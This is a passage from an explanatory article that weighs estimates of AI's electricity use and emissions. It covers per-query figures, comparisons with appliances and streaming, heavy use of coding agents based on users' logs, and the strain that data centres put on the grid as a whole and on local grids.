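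Ritchie welcomed a published method that people could challenge in detail, but did not adopt 0.24 Wh as her new number. She listed what the measurement excluded, adding that outside networks used a tiny amount of energy compared with the computing. She also noted that top-down estimates often come out higher than bottom-up ones, which suggests that bottom-up estimates miss something. She thought it was fine for most people to assume that a typical query uses between 0.3 and 3 Wh.

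The range includes the largest Llama model and many long answers. Its lower end is slightly above Google's measurement because Ritchie rounded 0.24 Wh up to match the 0.3 Wh she had already been using. Her conclusion in May already allowed for 3 Wh, so it didn't depend on a more exact figure.

### Seconds of television

Ritchie also compared 0.24 Wh with the energy used by household appliances. Each comparison implies a wattage for the appliance, which can be checked against the wattages she later chose for an online comparison tool in *Does that use a lot of energy?*

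| Appliance | Time in the August article | Power this implies | Power in the tool | Time at that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 9 seconds | 96 W | 60 to 90 W | 10 to 14 seconds |
| Microwave | 1 second | 864 W | 1,000 W | 0.9 seconds |
| Laptop | 17 seconds | 51 W | 50 W | 17 seconds |
| Fridge-freezer | 6 seconds | 144 W | 34 W on average | 25 seconds |

The television comparison comes from Google, which assumed a 100-watt set. It holds up well, as does the microwave comparison. The laptop figure is right for moderate work, but a modern laptop doing very little might draw only 10 watts, so the same energy could run it for 86 seconds.

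The fridge comparison is the one clear mistake. A fridge may draw about 144 watts while its compressor is running, but it is off for much of the day. In the tool, Ritchie assumes that a fridge-freezer uses 822 Wh a day, an average of 34 watts, so the prompt equals about 25 seconds of refrigeration. The August figure was about a quarter of that, though few people would worry about 25 seconds either.

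### The comparison tool and Preist's objection

Ritchie released the tool in February 2026 to show people roughly which activities use a lot of energy and which use very little. It covers household appliances, heating and travel, and users can change the hours or miles. She asked readers not to complain about small differences from their own appliances, because she was interested in orders of magnitude.

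The tool counts a ChatGPT query as 0.3 Wh. At that rate, boiling a full kettle uses 100 Wh, equal to about 330 queries, and driving a petrol car one mile uses 1,000 Wh, equal to about 3,300. Ritchie calls the 0.3 Wh a median for GPT-4o, but Epoch AI calculated it for an answer of assumed length. The tool also omits her range. At 3 Wh per query, the kettle would equal about 33 queries and the mile about 330.

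The streaming figures have a more serious problem. Ritchie gives 18 Wh for an hour of Netflix and 20 Wh for an hour of YouTube, counting transmission alone, so an hour of Netflix appears to use as much energy as 60 queries, excluding the television. Chris Preist, a researcher at the University of Bristol, objected in a comment under Ritchie's announcement. Ritchie took the figures from an International Energy Agency article that used work by Preist's team.

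Preist objected that the tool compared two kinds of quantity. The AI figure was marginal, meaning it counted only the extra energy each question uses and left out training. The streaming figures gave each viewer a share of the energy used by the whole network. But routers and other network equipment are always on and draw almost the same power however much data they carry, so if a viewer turns off Netflix, most of that 18 Wh is still used. Preist compared this to a public swimming pool, whose emissions can be divided among its swimmers even though one more swimmer adds almost nothing.

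Preist said from memory that the only additional equipment, Netflix's own delivery servers, used about 0.1 watts per stream. If so, an hour of streaming adds 0.1 Wh, the energy of a third of a query rather than 60. Preist added that the 18 Wh figure was out of date even as a share, because networks now carry much more data for the same energy.

This reverses the comparison between a query and transmission, but it makes little difference to the total energy used to watch television. A large set uses 90 Wh an hour. Adding Ritchie's figure for Netflix brings the total to 108 Wh, or 360 queries, and adding Preist's instead brings it to about 90 Wh, or 300 queries.

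Preist's distinction is right for one person deciding whether to watch another episode. It is less complete over several years, because companies eventually install more equipment as traffic grows, just as growing demand for chatbots encourages them to train new models. Google's 0.24 Wh is also not purely marginal, since it includes a share of the energy used by idle machines, though this accounts for only about a tenth of the figure.

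A fair comparison that counts a share of the network's energy towards streaming would also count a share of the energy for model development towards the query, as Epoch AI later did in its estimate of 0.6 Wh. An hour of Netflix transmission at 18 Wh would then equal 30 queries, or fewer if Preist is right that the network figure is too old.

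## 2026: AI agents and the total electricity use of AI

By 2026 many programmers and researchers had moved from chatbots to agents, which are AI tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that plan and carry out a task through many model calls. On 5 May, Ritchie repeated in her newsletter article *How much electricity does AI consume?* that asking a chatbot questions uses very little energy, but added that the footprint of a person who uses agents heavily is "not so negligible". In July she made many of the same points in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

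Both articles rely on *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, which the IEA published in April. Its figures for each kind of task come from AI Energy Score, a set of benchmarks that measure only the electricity used by the main chips. Those chips account for 50 to 60% of the electricity in the largest data centres, so Ritchie assumes the whole facility may use up to twice as much.

| Task | Main chips only | Whole facility, at most |
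|---|---|---|
| Medium text query | 0.05 Wh | 0.1 Wh |
| Long text query | 0.3 Wh | 0.6 Wh |
| Agent | 1.1 Wh | 2.2 Wh |
| Agent with reasoning | 50 Wh | 100 Wh |

The text figures agree fairly well with Google's 0.24 Wh. An agent in these tests makes four to six calls in a row, which helps explain why it uses more energy than a single answer. It is harder to explain why reasoning multiplies the agent's energy by about 45, since in Epoch AI's informal 2025 test, reasoning models wrote only about 2.5 times as many tokens as an ordinary one. Neither of Ritchie's articles explains the difference, and her estimate for heavy users depends on it.

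### Ritchie's heavy user

Ritchie imagined a person who gives an agent one complex task after another for most of a working day:

- 4 tasks an hour × 6 hours = 24 tasks
- 50 Wh for the chips × 2 = 100 Wh per task
- 24 × 100 Wh = 2,400 Wh, or 2.4 kWh a day

This is enough to run a tumble dryer for one cycle or drive an electric car eight miles. It is about 7% of the average American's electricity use, counting industry and services, and Ritchie called it "not nothing". The percentage is fairly low because Americans use so much electricity. The same amount would be 20% of the British supply of 12 kWh per person per day, the figure she used for comparison in 2025.

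If all 24 tasks were of the simpler kind, at 2.2 Wh each, the day's total would be only 53 Wh. The July article leaves out the heavy user. It gives the 50 Wh figure without doubling it and describes such requests as relatively small compared with a person's daily electricity use, which is true of one request but much less true of 24.

Ritchie did not convert the 2.4 kWh into carbon. On the average American grid, which emits 341 g of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the sum would be:

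- 2.4 kWh × 365 days = 876 kWh a year
- 876 kWh × 341 g ≈ 300 kg a year

A person who worked 230 days a year would emit about 190 kg. The full 300 kg is 27 times the 11 kg that Ritchie calculated in 2025 for ten chatbot queries a day, an estimate that was probably much too high. Someone would have to give up the 300 kg of agent use for a little over five years to save as much as skipping one transatlantic return flight, compared with 145 years for the ten queries a day.

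### Two users check their logs

Claude Code records the tokens it processes, so its users can test Ritchie's hypothetical day against real ones. Simon Couch, who works in software and often runs two or three agents at once, did this in January 2026. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) agreed with Ritchie about chatbots but suspected that he was the "extreme power user" she had excluded.

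His median session involved five messages from him and 19 automatic replies carrying the results of the agent's actions, such as a list of files. Each time, the model received the whole conversation again. The session processed about 592,000 tokens in all.

Couch converted tokens to energy using Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 input tokens. Anthropic charged five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads, and he assumed that the energy differed in the same proportion. That gives 390 Wh per million tokens read and 1,950 Wh per million written. Most of the tokens in a session are "cache reads", text the model has already processed and only has to retrieve from memory. Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal price for these, so Couch counted them at 39 Wh per million.

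Couch estimated 41 Wh for the median session and 1,300 Wh for the median day. The median day therefore uses as much electricity as about 32 median sessions, which suggests that a few long sessions use most of the electricity. He chose the 100,000-token case to be pessimistic. Using Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token input would have roughly halved his figures.

Couch also checked his estimate from the top down. His use cost about $17.50 a day, which works out to 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue of around $10 billion a year implies an average of 85 megawatts for answering users. Josh You of Epoch AI had put the company's actual figure at more than 80 megawatts. The match is encouraging, but You's figure is a rough minimum, so Couch's estimate could still be well below the truth.

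Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, estimated higher electricity use per prompt in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, which Skeptical Science reposted in August. Between 31 May and 25 July 2026 he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion processed tokens. His best estimate of the total electricity used is 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, or 600 times Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt.

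Only 0.4% of those tokens were text the model wrote. Cache reads made up 96%, so the energy estimate depends heavily on how much energy it takes to retrieve a token from memory. At Couch's rate, the cache reads alone would use 120 kWh. Like Couch, Hausfather assumed that a cache read uses a tenth of the energy of fresh input, but he tested values from 1% to 25% and ran his token counts through three published methods. The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share some assumptions. Couch's method and one of the others infer energy partly from Anthropic's prices, and the one-tenth ratio is also based partly on those prices.

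In Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?*, Hausfather defended using prices to estimate energy use, arguing that energy is a big part of the cost of running a model, though he said the link was "certainly not perfect". Ostrovsky says in Epoch AI's guide that energy costs are small compared with hardware costs. Prices can still be a rough guide if both costs rise with the time a task spends on a chip. But companies also set prices for commercial reasons, and Couch called his own use of them "pretty silly".

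Even so, the logs support Ritchie's guess of 24 tasks and 2.4 kWh a day. Hausfather averaged 20 prompts and 3.0 kWh a day, and Couch's median day used about half as much energy as Ritchie guessed. Even if all three estimates are wrong by a factor of two, a day of this work uses thousands of times as much energy as a chatbot query.

Her limit of four tasks an hour is less realistic. She reasoned that a complex task can take 15 minutes or more, but a person who runs several agents in parallel doesn't have to wait for one to finish. On Hausfather's heaviest day, when many agents worked on a large geospatial analysis, he used 11 kWh, more than a third of what an average American home uses in a day.

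According to Hausfather, a calculator that Masley released in June 2026 gives about 459 Wh for a Claude Opus agent session of 100,000 tokens. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, and he attributes the differences between the estimates to different kinds of use. That can't fully explain them, because Masley's figure works out at almost 4,600 Wh per million tokens, compared with 53 for Hausfather's total and 69 for Couch's median session. Masley may be counting only the tokens the model writes, but at Couch's rate for those, 100,000 tokens would still use less than half of 459 Wh.

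Hausfather's use would emit about 370 kg of CO2 equivalent over a year, with a range of 150 to 730 kg. This is about 2% of an average American's footprint, or half a return flight between San Francisco and New York. He thought the earlier chatbot figures were "basically right" but increasingly far from how people use AI.

That is more true of his profession than of the public. Ostrovsky reports that over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots. Even at his estimate of 0.6 Wh per reply, which includes model development, an average household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use.

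### Do small uses add up?

A common objection to Ritchie and Masley is that small uses by a billion people make a large total. Palat wrote in *You made AI photos, from Ghibli to the 80s* (September 2026) that billions of tiny queries add up to "a big climate question". One reader of the blog Crooked Timber argued that every percent matters when the world is trying to avoid catastrophic warming. A reader in the online discussion *the real energy use of agentic ai* said that policy and infrastructure are the real solutions, but supported restraint because it shows society what its values should be.

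In *For the climate, little things don't add up* (September 2025), Masley answered that if an activity causes one ten-thousandth of each person's emissions, it also causes one ten-thousandth of everyone's combined emissions. The activity's total in tonnes grows with the number of people, but so do the emissions from everything else they do. He compared worrying about prompts to stopping a microwave one second early and expecting a large effect if everyone in the world did the same.

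He then estimated that all AI, including many uses other than chatbots, caused about 0.07% of the world's emissions in 2024, and that 100 prompts a day would add 0.007% to a person's emissions. The second number is a mistake, because the same essay gives 28 g for 100 prompts, which is about 0.06% of an average American's daily emissions. The first number is now out of date, because he assumed that AI used 15% of data centres' electricity, and the IEA's figures for 2025 show AI-focused data centres using nearly a third. At the same emissions per kilowatt-hour, AI's share of the world's emissions would be about 0.16%. Even with both corrections, chatbots are not a large source of emissions.

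The argument about fractions is correct for text queries. A reader's objection that every percent matters also fails, because ordinary chat uses far less than 1%. But by the same reasoning, heavy use of agents does matter. If every American used agents as heavily as Ritchie's hypothetical user, the agents would consume 7% of American electricity, or roughly 300 TWh a year, almost twice what all the world's AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

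Masley's essay also has an invented character, Freddy, who is so addicted to ChatGPT that he sends 2,000 prompts a day, about one every 20 seconds. Quitting for a year would save 0.2 tonnes of CO2. Masley meant this as an absurd extreme, but Hausfather's estimate for his own work is almost double that.

A second form of the objection is that each user adds to the demand that companies can show investors. The IEA expects the pace of data centre construction to depend partly on the returns investors hope for. In the Crooked Timber post *AI Electricity use*, John Q (2026) argues that present demand is far too small to justify the companies' valuations. OpenAI already had 900 million weekly users, most of the people he knew used the free version, and he doubted that businesses would pay enough to make up the difference. A commenter replied that agents can run for days, so demand for them is limited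 only by the user's budget. If so, people who pay for agents send investors a much stronger signal of demand than people who ask a free chatbot for a recipe. Masley's fractions describe AI's share at one moment, so they don't show what present use leads companies to build.

### The missing 98%

Text queries also account for very little of the electricity AI uses in total. Ritchie used a calculation from the IEA's report with deliberately generous numbers. It assumes 10 billion queries a day, about four times what ChatGPT reports, and 1 Wh for each:

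- 10 billion × 1 Wh = 10 million kWh a day
- 10 million kWh × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, so the queries would account for about 2%, or less than 1% at 0.3 Wh each. Ritchie asked, "Where did the other 98% go?" and answered that nobody outside the companies knows.

Training the final version of a model accounts for little of it. Training Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the total. But companies also run many experiments and train models they never release. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research computing at three developers, including OpenAI. If final runs typically used a quarter of the electricity too, twenty developers that each trained a model on the scale of Grok 4 would use about 25 TWh, a sixth of the total. The share could be smaller,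 which would raise that number. The IEA nevertheless believes that the balance of energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", according to its report as quoted in *The IEA Weighs in*.

Agents probably didn't account for much of AI's electricity use in 2025 either. Consuming 155 TWh would take about 177 million people like Ritchie's heavy user, and ten million of them would use only about 9 TWh. Video generation uses a lot of energy per clip, but nobody has published how many clips people make. Ritchie thought the most plausible explanation was AI that people use without asking for it, such as summaries in search results, social media feeds, advertising, translation and content moderation. Businesses also use AI in office software, drug discovery and weather forecasting. Ritchie's explanation is a reasonable guess, but she had no measurements to support it.

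OpenAI's accounts point to a similar gap within a single company. John Q took its 2025 cost of serving customers, about $8 billion, and assumed that a quarter of this went on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives 20 TWh. But 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day, at the 0.34 Wh that Sam Altman claimed, would use only 0.3 TWh a year. A quarter is probably too high, since chips cost far more than the power they use. SemiAnalysis's chip prices in 2023 imply a share of a twelfth, but that still gives almost 7 TWh, more than 20 times the figure for the queries. The $8 billion also paid for images, video, coding tools and other companies' use of OpenAI's models, which may explain the gap. The 0.34 Wh figure may also leave out much of the electricity an average query needs.

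The 155 TWh is also an estimate, which the IEA models from the number of servers shipped and the power they draw. S&P Global, a data company, estimates that all data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, while the IEA estimates 485 TWh. Ritchie attributes 150 to 200 TWh of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P counts. The remaining gap of roughly 100 to 150 TWh is nearly as large as the IEA's whole figure for AI. An error of that size would change AI's share of world electricity, which Ritchie puts at 0.5%, but it would not make text queries a large part of AI's consumption.

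So the calculation answers people who blame ordinary chatbot users for the growth of data centres. It doesn't show that the growth is harmless.

### Rising demand and local grids

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. But the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while the world's total electricity demand grew by 3%. Efficiency kept data centres' energy use almost flat in the 2010s, as Ritchie noted in her first article on AI, but it no longer does.

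The IEA still expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity, and AI-focused ones to triple their use by then. Kauf (2026) said in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a June presentation for the IEA, that growth on this scale implies a surge in new uses such as agents, because simple text tasks need so little electricity. The IEA's highest and lowest scenarios for 2030 are each within about 100 TWh of its central one, because companies have already started much of the construction and shortages of chips and grid connections limit the rest. The scenarios diverge widely after 2030.

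Ritchie concluded that data centres would remain a relatively small share of the world's electricity use in the coming years. The IEA's figures support this, though she noted that some critics consider the agency among the most conservative forecasters. Her conclusion is much less useful for the United States, where data centres already use 5% of electricity and could account for half of the growth in demand by 2030.

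The clustering of data centres that Ritchie warned about in 2024 has also increased. They now use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity, up from about 17% in her first article, and over a quarter of Virginia's. Masley accepts that this is a strain. In an overview of his writing on AI and the environment, he calls it a paradox that data centres put "uniquely large concentrated demand on local grids" while remaining a tiny part of global demand.

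The evidence on household bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study which found that states with many data centres, including Virginia, often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But in the first quarter of 2026 wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts instead.

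Local air pollution is easier to trace. xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis to power the data centre where it trained Grok 4. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Many other companies are planning their own power plants because grid connections take so long, and Hausfather reports that nearly three quarters of this planned capacity would burn gas. He calculates that running his agents on largely clean power would cut their emissions by about 90%, far more than he could save by choosing his prompts carefully.
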